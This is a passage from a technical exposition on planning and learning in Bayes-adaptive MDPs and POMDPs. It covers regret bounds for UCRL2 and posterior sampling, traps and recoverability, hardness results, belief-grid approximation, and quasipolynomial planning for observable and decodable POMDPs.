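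A rough calculation shows how fast the errors fade. Let $S$ be the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. After $n$ trials of an action in a state, the range for its transition probabilities has a width of about $\sqrt{S/n}$. An error of that size costs at most about $D$ times as much reward, where $D$ is the diameter: the agent can get from any state to any other in $D$ steps on average, so no state is worth more than $D$ steps of reward above another. The total over $T$ steps is largest when the agent spreads its trials evenly over the $SA$ pairs of states and actions, which gives about

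$$D\cdot SA\cdot\sqrt{S\cdot\frac{T}{SA}}=DS\sqrt{AT}.$$

Jaksch and colleagues prove this bound, up to logarithmic factors, for the regret of UCRL2, where regret means the total reward lost over $T$ steps, without rescaling. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. In both bounds, the regret per step falls like $1/\sqrt T$.

Boone and Zhang describe the first polynomial-time algorithm with a regret bound whose main term matches the best known lower bound, again up to logarithmic factors. That term is $\sqrt{BSAT}$, where $B$, the bias span, is how much more total reward the agent can expect from the best starting state than from the worst. $B$ is never larger than $D$ and can be much smaller. With 20 states, two actions and $B=D=10$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the UCRL2 bound drops below 0.01 per step after 800 million steps, and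 the main term of the newer bound does so after 4 million. However, the newer bound has a second term that grows like $T^{9/20}$ and, with these sizes, exceeds the main term until $T$ is around $10^{68}$, so the improvement is in the growth rate and gives no better guarantee at this scale.

Posterior sampling achieves similar bounds without explicit optimism. Given what the agent has seen, the hypothesis it draws and the true one have the same probability distribution, so their best achievable values are equal on average. The expected regret is therefore the average difference between the value the drawn hypothesis predicts for its own best policy and the value that policy actually achieves. When the prediction is much too high, the policy visits states where the drawn hypothesis predicts badly, and those visits correct the agent's belief.

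*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) used this argument to prove a Bayesian regret bound of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$ for any prior. The agent acts in episodes of known length $\tau$ and returns to the start after each one. *Near-optimal Bayesian Solution For Unknown Discrete Markov Decision Process* (2019) reports a later extension to a single unbroken run, where a bound on the span replaces $\tau$. A variant in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* has a regret bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ that holds in every communicating MDP, not only on average over a prior.

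These bounds carry over to discounted rewards. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent, on average, to a run that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and so lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. Regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ over such a run, rescaled by $1-\gamma$, comes to at most about

$$DS\sqrt{A(1-\gamma)},$$

which tends to 0 in the long-horizon limit. Comparing the agent with the hindsight value adds only a term of order $D(1-\gamma)$ because, as Jaksch and colleagues note, the best total reward over $T$ steps exceeds $T$ times the best long-run average by at most the order of $D$.

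The Bayes-optimal value lies between the agent's own value and the hindsight value, so when the gap between them closes, the agent becomes Bayes-optimal in the limit. UCRL2 closes this gap without using the prior. With a long horizon and no traps, the agent has time to learn what it needs to know, so the hard problem of weighing one hypothesis against another matters little.

### Why the same algorithms walk into traps

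If there is a trap, the diameter is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. The algorithms can also do very badly. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, with a one-way door to another room. Under the prior, there is a 1% chance that the other room gives 1 per step and a 99% chance that it gives nothing. The Bayes-optimal policy is to stay and receive 0.9 per step.

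An optimistic agent has no data about what is behind the door, so it plans with its most favourable model, in which the other room gives a reward of 1 per step. It goes through at once, and its expected value is about 0.01. An agent that uses posterior sampling stays where it is until it draws the 1% hypothesis. Staying gives it no evidence about the other room, so each new draw has the same 1% chance of picking that hypothesis. If the agent draws a new hypothesis every 100 steps, it goes through the door after about 10,000 steps on average, and in the long-horizon limit its value is also 0.01. Optimism normally works because an agent that finds less reward than it expected can go back and use what it has learned.

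Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, formulate a more general condition for this kind of recovery. ("Thompson sampling" is another name for posterior sampling.) Their environments don't need to be MDPs: the state may be hidden, and what happens next may depend on the entire history. Imagine one agent that plays optimally from the start and another that follows the worst possible policy until step $t$ and plays optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects at step $t$ vanishes as $t$ grows:

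$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb E^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_t)\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_t)\big]\Big|\to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and $V^*$ is the best value from there on.

Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of posterior sampling grows more slowly than time in every recoverable environment, for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't bound how long an agent must wait. A one-way door into an equally good room satisfies recoverability, but the door in the example violates it.

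Recoverability also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that always looks about 100 steps ahead loses as much from a 50-step detour in its thousandth year as in its first. This horizon must therefore grow with time for ordinary communicating MDPs to count as recoverable, but the regret theorem requires it to grow more slowly than time.

Without recoverability, posterior sampling is still asymptotically optimal, meaning that in the long run it does nearly as well as the best policy would *from the agent's current situation*. This guarantee is weak, because every action is optimal once the agent is in a trap from which nothing can be gained. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, in case one of them contains a hidden reward.

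### Four versions of one game

The regret bounds show that planning is easy when every hypothesis is communicating, the true hypothesis stays fixed and the horizon is long. Changing one feature of the clause construction at a time shows which of these conditions matter.

As before, the agent sets $n$ variables in order and reaches the good state if its assignment satisfies the hidden clause, one of $m$. Let $v$ be the largest fraction of the clauses that one assignment can satisfy. "Hard" in the table means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a success probability within $1/(2m)$ of the best possible.

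| Version | After a failed attempt | Time | Hidden clause | Best chance of success | Near-optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | Bad sink | Long | Fixed | $v$ | Hard |
| Restart | Back to the first variable | Long | Fixed | 1 | Easy |
| Restart with a deadline | Back to the first variable | One attempt | Fixed | $v$ | Hard |
| Restart with a new clause | Back to the first variable | Long | New for each attempt | $v$ in each attempt | Hard |

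The trap version is the original construction: when the formula is satisfiable, only a satisfying assignment comes that close to the best.

With a restart in place of the trap, the agent doesn't need to solve the formula. It can try any assignment at all. If that fails, every literal in the hidden clause was false, so the opposite assignment makes every one of them true and succeeds. This takes at most $2n$ steps, so the value is at least

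$$\gamma^{2n}\ge 1-2n(1-\gamma).$$

For 50 variables and a horizon of 40,000 steps, this figure is at least 0.9975, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. If the agent can also leave the good state and start again, which it has no reason to do, every hypothesis is communicating, with a diameter of at most $2n$.

Posterior sampling also solves this version, but more slowly. It draws a clause, plays to satisfy it, and rules out at least that clause if the attempt fails. With 200 clauses, it can take up to 200 attempts, or 10,000 steps, while the trick with opposites takes at most 100 steps.

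Finding the *exact* optimum can still be NP-hard without a trap. Suppose a successful agent has to wait until the end of the attempt before the rewards begin. A success on the first attempt is then worth $\gamma^n$ and a success on the second is worth $\gamma^{2n}$. The best policy satisfies as many clauses as possible on the first attempt and uses the opposite assignment on the second, so

$$V^{\text{Bayes}}=v\gamma^n+(1-v)\gamma^{2n}.$$

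Removing the trap leaves the problem hard, because anyone who could compute this value exactly could work out $v$. But a better first assignment can then gain at most the reward for $n$ steps, which is negligible over a long horizon.

### When time is short

Now suppose the agent has exactly $n$ steps and gets a reward of 1 if it is in the good state at the end. It can still restart after a failure, and no state is a trap, but it has no time for another attempt. The best chance of success is again $v$, and the proof is the same as for the trap.

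The stronger results also hold when every mistake can be undone. Suppose that in the graph problem of the previous section, a mistake sends the agent back to the first vertex instead of to the bad sink, and the agent has time for only one pass through the $N$ vertices. The Bayes-optimal value is still the size of the largest independent set divided by $N$, so no fast planner can guarantee much more than $1/N$ of the best value. With a long horizon, the agent could mark one vertex at a time and succeed within $N$ attempts.

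A similar difficulty occurs whenever an agent has to identify a hypothesis through a series of tests. Suppose a machine has one of 1,000 possible faults, and each test gives a yes-or-no answer. Tests that split the remaining faults evenly identify the fault in about ten steps, while tests that each rule out a single fault take about 500 on average. A plan for choosing each test based on the earlier answers is a decision tree, and Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the tree with the fewest tests on average is NP-hard. Fast greedy methods come within a factor of order $\log N$ of the minimum for $N$ hypotheses. For general priors, no fast algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless P = NP.

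None of these tests does any permanent harm. If the agent has a million steps in which to use the repaired machine, running 500 tests reduces its reward by 0.05%, but if it has 50 steps, it loses nearly all of its reward by choosing tests badly.

Computing the minimum regret of a good learner is hard even in communicating MDPs. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) studies learners that do well in every MDP of a given class. In any particular MDP, such a learner's regret must be at least a constant times $\log T$, where the constant depends on how much exploration it takes to rule out the alternatives. Computing that constant is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. However, the bound grows only like $\log T$, so it becomes negligible compared with $T$.

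Posterior sampling can also do badly over a short horizon, even when the Bayes-optimal policy is easy to find. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent chooses repeatedly among $n+1$ levers. The first always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. One of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With 1,000 unknown levers, 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.0005$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and loses 0.5 in total relative to always pulling the best lever. The first lever isn't optimal under any hypothesis, so posterior sampling never pulls it. It tries the other levers one after another and loses about 500, even though it could switch to the first lever at any step.

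### When the unknown keeps changing

In the last version of the game, every attempt takes $n$ steps and pays 1 at the end if one of the values satisfied the hidden clause. The agent then returns to the first variable, and the game independently draws a new clause at random. The agent learns nothing about the new clause from earlier attempts, so its chance of success is never above $v$. Repeating the best assignment gives it a chance of $v$ on every attempt.

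If the formula is satisfiable, a planner that succeeds in at least $1-1/(2m)$ of its attempts on average must at some point use a satisfying assignment. We could find that assignment by simulating the planner and checking each assignment it tries. A longer horizon gives the agent more attempts, but each is as hard as the first. As with the trap, this applies to horizons polynomial in the size of the problem. By Håstad's theorem, no fast planner can even guarantee a success rate noticeably above 7/8 on satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause.

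*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies problems of this type. In a latent MDP, a random draw picks one of $N$ MDPs at the start of each episode, and the agent doesn't learn which. Planning for one episode is therefore planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP with a deadline. The paper's examples of planning guarantees match the earlier results for Bayes-adaptive MDPs. One method comes within a small additive error of the optimum but takes time exponential in $N$. The best memoryless policy earns at least $1/N$ of the optimum, but finding it is NP-hard.

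Kwon and colleagues also consider an agent that doesn't know the $N$ MDPs in advance but is told after each episode which one it was in. With this information, it can learn the MDPs in a polynomial number of episodes. But the learning algorithm still must call a planner before every episode, and the regret bound compares the agent with what that planner can achieve. In the clause game, knowing all the previous clauses doesn't help the agent satisfy the next one.

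Occasional changes are less harmful. Jaksch and colleagues adapt UCRL2 to an MDP that changes $\ell$ times and prove a regret bound of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt A$. For a fixed number of changes, the bound grows more slowly than $T$. If the MDP changes every $n$ steps, $\ell$ is $T/n$ and the bound is proportional to $T$, so it no longer guarantees that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible.

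A trap, as defined here, permanently lowers the best long-run reward. A failed attempt doesn't, because the agent's prospects at the start of the next episode are exactly as good as before. The failed attempt is irreversible in the sense that the agent never gets that episode back, but so is every wasted step in any MDP.

Irreversibility therefore makes the difference between hard and easy planning when the unknown hypothesis is fixed and the horizon is long. With a short deadline or a constantly changing hypothesis, near-optimal planning is just as hard without traps. Traps also don't always make planning hard, as the two-sink example showed.

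### A small diameter does not make learning fast

A small diameter means that the agent can undo any mistake quickly, but it may still need a long horizon to learn. Kosoy gives an example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. An agent types bits into a terminal, and the state is the string it has typed so far. If it completes the correct password of $n$ bits, it reaches a state with reward 1, where it can stay as long as it likes. If it completes a wrong password, it has to start again with an empty string. No other state has any reward.

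If the agent knew the $n$-bit password, it could get from any state to any other within about $2n$ steps. But all passwords are equally likely, so it has to try half of them on average. For a 40-bit password, the diameter is at most about 80, but finding the password takes around $2.2\times10^{13}$ steps.

In simpler problems, such as choosing among levers, regret can scale with the square root of the amount of information to be learned. Kosoy uses the password game to rule out a similar bound that depends only on the diameter and the length of the environment's shortest description. The agent has only $n$ bits to learn, and the diameter and description length are both of order $n$, but the learning time is of order $n2^n$. The UCRL2 bound is consistent with this because it also depends on the number of states, which is about $2^n$ here.

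The game is hard for a different reason than the clause construction is. The agent can easily find a Bayes-optimal policy, since trying the passwords in any order is as good as any other plan, and its losses come entirely from not knowing which password is correct.

Kwon and colleagues use a similar idea to prove a lower bound on the number of episodes needed to learn an unknown latent MDP. In their construction, one particular sequence of actions earns a reward under one of the $N$ MDPs, and a wrong sequence reveals nothing. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes at least on the order of $(SA/N)^N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $S=100$ states, $A=2$ actions and $N=10$ MDPs, $(SA/N)^N$ is about $10^{13}$. The bound counts episodes, so it applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power. However, it is for agents that don't know the candidate MDPs in advance, and a Bayesian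 planner starts with a list of them.

### When the agent observes nothing

Being able to recover from mistakes helps less when the agent can't see what happens. In a blind MDP, where the agent gets no observations, no algorithm can even approximate the best long-run average reward in every case. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of blind MDPs for which such an algorithm exists.

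Their condition is ergodicity, which means that the starting state gradually stops affecting where the system is, whatever the agent does. If two copies of the system start in different states and undergo the same long sequence of actions, the probabilities of where they end up must become nearly identical, and the same number of steps must be enough for every sequence. In an ergodic blind MDP, the effects of every mistake therefore fade without any corrective action. This is stronger than being communicating, which only requires that *some* policy can undo a mistake.

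For example, suppose each step has a one-in-ten chance of sending the system to one particular state, regardless of the action. After 44 steps, the chance that this has never happened is below 1%. The agent's belief therefore depends almost entirely on its last 44 actions, and a planner can treat that list of actions as the state of an ordinary MDP. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a finite MDP can approximate any ergodic blind MDP in this way, so an algorithm can compute the best long-run average to any desired accuracy. Whether that average exceeds an exact threshold remains undecidable.

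But the algorithm isn't necessarily fast. With two actions, there are about $1.8\times10^{13}$ sequences of length 44. Chatterjee and colleagues deliberately leave the running time aside. So the result shows that forgetting can make an unsolvable problem solvable, but leaves open whether the problem can be solved in a practical amount of time.

### Mistakes that last a long time

The versions of the game with a trap and with a restart are the two ends of a scale. Suppose a failed attempt drops the agent into a ditch from which it takes $L$ steps on average to climb out, with the same chance of escape at every step. If the horizon $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is much longer than an attempt, a success after one spell in the ditch is worth about $h/(h+L)$. An agent whose first assignment satisfies a share $u$ of the clauses, and whose second attempt uses the opposite assignment, then falls short of the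 Bayes-optimal value by about

$$(v-u)\,\frac{L}{h+L}.$$

The factor $v-u$ is the loss from failing to solve the hard problem when the mistake is permanent, and the fraction is the share of that loss that remains when the mistake can be undone. For a ditch that takes 1,000 steps to escape, 91% of the loss remains at a horizon of 100 steps, half at 1,000 steps and 1% at 100,000 steps.

Kosoy calls a reversible mistake that takes a long time to undo a "quasi-trap". It behaves like a trap on short timescales and like an ordinary delay on long ones. Kosoy considers the usual regret bounds unsatisfactory because the worst possible mistake determines the guarantee. A single severe quasi-trap raises the diameter of the entire MDP, even if it lies far from anywhere a sensible agent would go. Kosoy suggests that an agent should be optimistic about what it can easily find out and pessimistic about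 what is hard to find out. This might lead to bounds that depend on how common traps and quasi-traps are along the route an optimal agent would take.

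## Do few hypotheses or informative observations make planning tractable?

The hardness proofs for Bayes-adaptive MDPs need many hypotheses, one for each clause of a formula or each vertex of a graph. A formula with three clauses is easy to solve, so these proofs do not apply to an agent with three hypotheses. For any fixed number of hypotheses, a planner can get as close as we like to the Bayes-optimal value in polynomial time, even when there are traps, but the number of hypotheses appears in the exponent of the running time.

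### Similar beliefs have similar values

The method relies on the fact that a small change in the agent's belief cannot change the Bayes-optimal value by much. Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1, and let $V_i^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $i$. With belief $b$, the policy is worth $\sum_i b(i)V_i^\pi$. Changing the belief from $b'$ to $b$ therefore raises its value by

$$\sum_i\big(b(i)-b'(i)\big)V_i^\pi\ \le\sum_{i:\,b(i)>b'(i)}\big(b(i)-b'(i)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_i|b(i)-b'(i)|.$$

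The inequality holds because hypotheses that lose probability cannot raise the total, and every other hypothesis adds at most the probability it gains. The right-hand side is the amount of probability that must move between hypotheses to turn $b'$ into $b$, and it serves as the distance between the two beliefs.

Since this is true of every policy, it is true of the best policy for $b$, so the Bayes-optimal value changes by at most the distance between the beliefs. Bordais and Raskin prove this property, called Lipschitz continuity, as a lemma. If the two sinks of the earlier example give rewards of 0 and 1, the Bayes-optimal value is the probability of the more likely environment. Moving the belief from 0.5 to 0.6 then raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, the largest change the lemma allows.

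The lemma holds even when mistakes cannot be undone. An agent that plans with a slightly wrong belief may enter a trap, but any policy's chance of doing so is nearly the same under that belief as under the correct one, so the error lowers the agent's average reward only slightly.

### A grid of beliefs

A planner can therefore replace the continuum of beliefs with a finite grid, as in the method described at the start. The grid consists of the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/n$. The planner rounds a belief to the grid by rounding every probability but one down to a multiple of $1/n$ and giving what is left over to the remaining hypothesis. This moves at most $(N-1)/n$ of the probability.

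Let $H$ be the number of steps, and divide rewards by $H$ so that the total lies between 0 and 1. The planner fills in a table backwards from the last step, with an entry for each state $s$, grid belief $g$ and number $t$ of steps to go:

$$\hat V_t(s,g)=\max_a\Big(\tfrac1H R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,g,a)\,\hat V_{t-1}\big(s',\text{round}(g')\big)\Big).$$

Here $g'$ is the belief after the move to $s'$. If rounding moves at most $\eta$ of the probability, each step adds at most $\eta$ to the error in the table, for a total of at most $H\eta$. The agent then follows the table, rounding its belief in the same way after every step. The reward it earns differs from the value in the table by at most another $H\eta$, because the lemma also covers fixed policies. The total loss is therefore at most $2H\eta$.

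To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the planner can set $\eta=\varepsilon/(2H)$. The number of grid beliefs is then at most

$$\Big(e\big(\tfrac{2H}{\varepsilon}+1\big)\Big)^{N-1}.$$

For a fixed $N$, the number of grid beliefs and the running time are both polynomial in $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and a loss of 0.01, the grid has 20,001 beliefs with two hypotheses, 800 million with three, and about $5\times10^{41}$ with ten. Unless P = NP, no method can keep the exponent bounded as $N$ grows, because such a method would solve the formulas in the hardness proofs in polynomial time.

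Traps need no special treatment, because an action that is fatal under some hypotheses has a lower value in the table wherever those hypotheses are likely.

For discounted rewards, Hsu and colleagues count how many small balls it takes to cover the beliefs an agent can reach, and their bound shows how much it helps to see the state. With $S$ visible states, $N$ hypotheses and balls of radius $\delta$, the number is at most

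$$S\,\Big(\frac N\delta\Big)^{N}.$$

If the agent could not see the state either, the bound would be $(SN/\delta)^{SN}$. With 100 states and three hypotheses, seeing the state reduces the exponent from 300 to 3.

### Two hypotheses and many decimal places

The grid needs more than $10^{15}$ beliefs to keep the error below $2^{-50}$, although $2^{-50}$ takes only about 50 binary digits to write. Unless P = NP, no planner can meet such error bounds in time polynomial in the number of digits, even with two hypotheses.

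For example, suppose an agent has to divide a list of whole numbers, each at least 2, into two groups. Under hypothesis 1, putting a number $v$ in group 1 takes the agent to a good sink with probability $1-1/v$, and putting it in group 2 does nothing. Under hypothesis 2, the groups swap roles. If the agent has not reached the good sink after placing the last number, it falls into a bad one.

The agent has choices to make only while it is still going through the list, so a policy is a fixed division into groups. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the products of the numbers in the two groups. With an even prior, the chance of failure is

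$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac1X+\frac1Y\Big).$$

Every division has the same product $XY$, so the chance of failure is smallest when $X=Y$. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6, the best division puts 6 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other, and it fails one time in six. Computing the Bayes-optimal value therefore determines whether a list can be split into two groups with equal products, which is an NP-complete problem.

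With 40 numbers, however, any division into two groups of 20 fails less than one time in a million, so it is easy to find a plan within 0.01 of the optimum.

Bordais and Raskin reach the same conclusion through the worst-case problem, whose value is the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all priors. With two environments, a prior is a single number, so a search can find this lowest value with only a few calls to a very precise Bayesian planner. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* had already proved the worst-case problem NP-hard for two environments, even when the transition probabilities are simple fractions.

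### Why a fixed unknown helps

The grid method needs a deadline or a discount factor because its error grows with the number of steps. Without either, an algorithm can still approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, but not in a general POMDP, because the hidden part of a Bayes-adaptive MDP is fixed.

Before an observation, the average of the agent's possible next beliefs equals its present belief:

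$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,b'(i)=\sum_{s'}b(i)\,T_i(s'\mid s,a)=b(i).$$

In the card game, the probability of "more 1s" starts at 1/4, then moves to 2/5 with probability 5/12 or to 1/7 with probability 7/12, so its expected value is still $1/6+1/12=1/4$. The prior is therefore the average of the possible updated beliefs. The entropy of an average of beliefs is never less than the average of their entropies, so the expected entropy cannot rise.

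If the hidden state can change, an agent can lose certainty it has gained. For example, if someone secretly swapped the deck half the time between draws, a player who had been certain the deck was the common type would go back to thinking both types equally likely. Bordais and Raskin prove that expected entropy never rises in a POMDP exactly when an agent that knows the state is sure to know it after the next action and observation. A computer can check this condition quickly by going through every combination of state, action and observation.

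The hidden state can also change as the agent acts. Suppose a robot doesn't know where it started, but its moves have predictable effects. Once it learns its position, it never loses track of it, and each possible starting point can serve as a hypothesis. Bordais and Raskin show how to turn any POMDP in which the agent never loses track of a known state into an equivalent Bayes-adaptive MDP, provided the agent can observe when it has achieved its goal. The resulting MDP may be exponentially larger.

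Their planner for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, outlined earlier, drops hypotheses as the evidence against them builds up. It receives a belief, an error tolerance $\tau$ and a budget of $m$ *distinguishing* actions (those whose outcome probabilities differ between hypotheses), and does the following:

1. If only one hypothesis is left, it solves an ordinary MDP.
2. If the least likely hypothesis has probability at most $\tau/(3N)$, or the budget has run out, it transfers that hypothesis's probability to another one, resets the budget and calls itself on the shorter list.
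3. Otherwise, it goes through every distinguishing action and every possible outcome, updates the belief, and calls itself to find the value from there. The budget falls by one, or resets if the outcome has ruled out a hypothesis.
4. It replaces each of these outcomes with a lottery between a winning sink and a losing sink, in which the chance of winning is the value it has just found. All the remaining actions behave identically under every hypothesis, so the result is an ordinary MDP, which it solves.

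With two hypotheses and a tolerance of 0.03, the planner drops a hypothesis once its probability is at most 0.005. In the card game, this happens when one type is eight cards ahead. The lemma implies that dropping the other type changes the value by at most 0.005.

The budget deals with runs in which the evidence stays balanced. Such runs are rare because evidence tends to favour the truth. If hypothesis 1 is true, a distinguishing action changes the logarithm of the odds on hypothesis 2 by an average of

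$$\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\log\frac{T_2(s'\mid s,a)}{T_1(s'\mid s,a)}<0.$$

In the card game, each draw halves the odds on the wrong type with probability 2/3 and doubles them with probability 1/3. Three draws therefore produce one net halving on average, and after 60 draws the odds against the wrong type are typically around a million to one. In larger problems, the usual theorem about sums of random quantities doesn't apply directly, because the agent's choices make the steps depend on one another. Bordais and Raskin adapt its proof using the fact that the average change in the log odds is negative whatever the agent does.

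The calls are nested at most about $Nm$ deep, and the planner needs to keep only one branch in memory at a time. The memory bounds given earlier therefore follow from the size of $m$. This is polynomial if the probabilities in the input are written in unary ($n$ marks for the number $n$) and can be exponential if they are written in ordinary notation.

Because the value changes so little with the prior, Bordais and Raskin can also run the planner on a grid of priors and take the lowest result as the worst-case value. This saves memory compared with the previous method, which needed a doubly exponential amount, but it doesn't save time, because the number of branches can still be exponential in $m$, even for two hypotheses.

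### Observations that separate beliefs

A different way to make planning easier is to require that observations carry information about the hidden state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, by Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi, states this as a condition on beliefs. Write $Ob$ for the probabilities that belief $b$ gives to the next observation, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ for the sum of absolute differences. A POMDP is $\kappa$-observable if every two beliefs satisfy

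$$\lVert Ob-Ob'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \kappa\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1.$$

A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa=1/2$. The random readings have the same distribution under both beliefs, so they cancel out, leaving half the original difference.

Assuming a standard conjecture about 3SAT, Golowich and colleagues show that planning can take close to exponential time even when every two hidden states produce different distributions of observations. Such observations can fail to distinguish between two beliefs about the state. Suppose the hidden state consists of two bits, and a sensor picks one at random, says which it picked and shows its value. Any two states give different distributions of readings, but an agent that thinks the bits are equal (00 or 11 with even chances) expects the same distribution as one that thinks they differ (01 or 10 with even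 chances).

Observability lets the agent forget old information. Suppose one observer has followed the process from the start and has the exact belief $b$. A second observer arrives with a uniform belief $b'$ and from then on sees the same actions and observations. The transitions cannot push the two beliefs further apart. Observations pull them together on average, which Golowich and colleagues measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $b'$ predicts outcomes drawn from $b$. The expected divergence after an observation is

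$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\Vert\,b')-\mathrm{KL}(Ob\,\Vert\,Ob')\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(b\,\Vert\,b')-\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\lVert b-b'\rVert_1^2.$$

If the two beliefs are far apart, observability forces their predictions apart as well, and the next observation corrects the second observer.

This inequality alone gives slow convergence. To bring the beliefs within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it needs a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon$, and the accuracy that planning requires would make this longer than the horizon. With a different measure of divergence, Golowich and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks exponentially, so that on the order of $\kappa^{-4}\log(SH/\varepsilon)$ steps are enough. The agent can then choose its actions from a window of recent actions and observations, starting each time from a uniform belief. A planner fills in a table with one row for each possible window, which takes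 time

$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4},$$

where $O$, $A$ and $S$ are the numbers of observations, actions and hidden states, $C$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss in total reward when each step pays between 0 and 1.

For a fixed $\kappa$, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The constants are still too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. In the proof, the gap shrinks by a factor of $1-\kappa^4/2^{40}$ per step, so even for $\kappa=1/2$ the window would be more than $10^{13}$ steps long.

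Planning becomes possible because old information stops mattering, as in the ergodic blind MDPs of the previous section. Those MDPs needed transitions that erase the effects of the past, but observability puts no condition on the transitions, so it allows traps.

The running time cannot improve much if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which is the conjecture that solving 3SAT with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. Golowich and colleagues turn a 3SAT formula into a POMDP with many rounds, each with a new hidden clause. Each action sets about $\sqrt n$ variables, so a round lasts about $\sqrt n$ steps. The sensor shows the full state with a fixed probability and a random state otherwise.

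In most rounds the agent soon learns the clause. But there are so many rounds that in some of them every reading is random, and the agent can be confident of passing those only by using a satisfying assignment. The POMDP's size $K$ is about $2^{c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c$, so $K^{\log K}$ is about $2^{c^2n}$. A planner much faster than quasi-polynomial would therefore solve 3SAT faster than the conjecture allows.

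### Guessing the hidden state

These results do not cover an agent that sees its state but doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The hidden state is then the pair $(s,i)$, and the observation is $s$. Two beliefs that agree about $s$ but differ about $i$ produce identical observations, so $\kappa=0$. The agent also should not forget early observations, because it may learn on its first step which hypothesis is true and need that knowledge a thousand steps later.

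*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses a weaker condition that applies here. A decoder is a rule, possibly a random one, that guesses the hidden state from a single observation. A POMDP is $d$-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least $d$, whatever the hidden state is. The sensor that shows one of two bits has $\kappa=0$ but $d=1/2$, because a decoder can guess the other bit at random and be right half the time.

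Every $\kappa$-observable POMDP is at least $\kappa^2/9$-decodable, so the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues also applies to decodable POMDPs. Decodability is easier to check than observability, because a linear program finds the best decoder in polynomial time, while computing the best $\kappa$ is NP-hard.

If the agent knew that a guess was right, it could discard everything that happened before it. It never knows this, so Dobson and colleagues keep track of how long ago the last reliable guess might have been:

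1. Find the best decoder and attach its guess to every observation. This tells the agent nothing new.
2. Treat each guess as if it came from a hidden coin flip. With probability $d/2$ the coin comes up heads and the guess is certainly right. With tails, the observation and guess come from whatever distribution makes the overall probabilities correct.
3. Choose a window of length $L=\lceil\frac2d\log\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}\rceil$. A run of $L$ tails is so unlikely that the planner can pretend that all rewards stop after one, at a cost of at most $\varepsilon/4$.
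4. Write the belief as a mixture over the time since the last heads. If that was $q$ steps ago, the state at that moment was the guess made then, and the window contains everything needed to work out the state now.
5. Store the weights of this mixture, which carry the information from before the window. There are only about $L$ of them, and the planner updates them by Bayes' rule and rounds them to a grid.
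6. Fill in a table backwards, with one row for each time, window and set of rounded weights.

Rounding errors add up as they did for the grid of beliefs, and the grid is fine enough to keep them below another $\varepsilon/4$. (In the first few steps there may not have been any heads yet, in which case the planner works forward from the starting belief.) A final step replaces the decoder's random guesses with fixed ones without lowering the value. The running time is at most

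$$\text{poly(input size)}\cdot\Big(\frac{C_1AOSH}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/d}$$

for some constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$.

Unlike the previous method, this one works even when early observations stay relevant. A fact learned on the first step can still affect the belief a thousand steps later through the weights.

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP the decoder can read off the state and guess one of the $N$ hypotheses at random. It is right with probability $1/N$, and no decoder does better in the worst case, because its $N$ chances of naming each hypothesis in a given state add up to at most 1. The theorem therefore applies with $d=1/N$, and the exponent becomes proportional to

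$$N\log(H/\varepsilon).$$

So $N$ is in the exponent again, now multiplied by a logarithm, and the simple grid is faster. For two hypotheses, 100 steps and an average loss of 0.01 per step, the window is 43 steps long. With two actions, there are about $9\times10^{12}$ action sequences of that length, compared with 20,001 beliefs in the grid.

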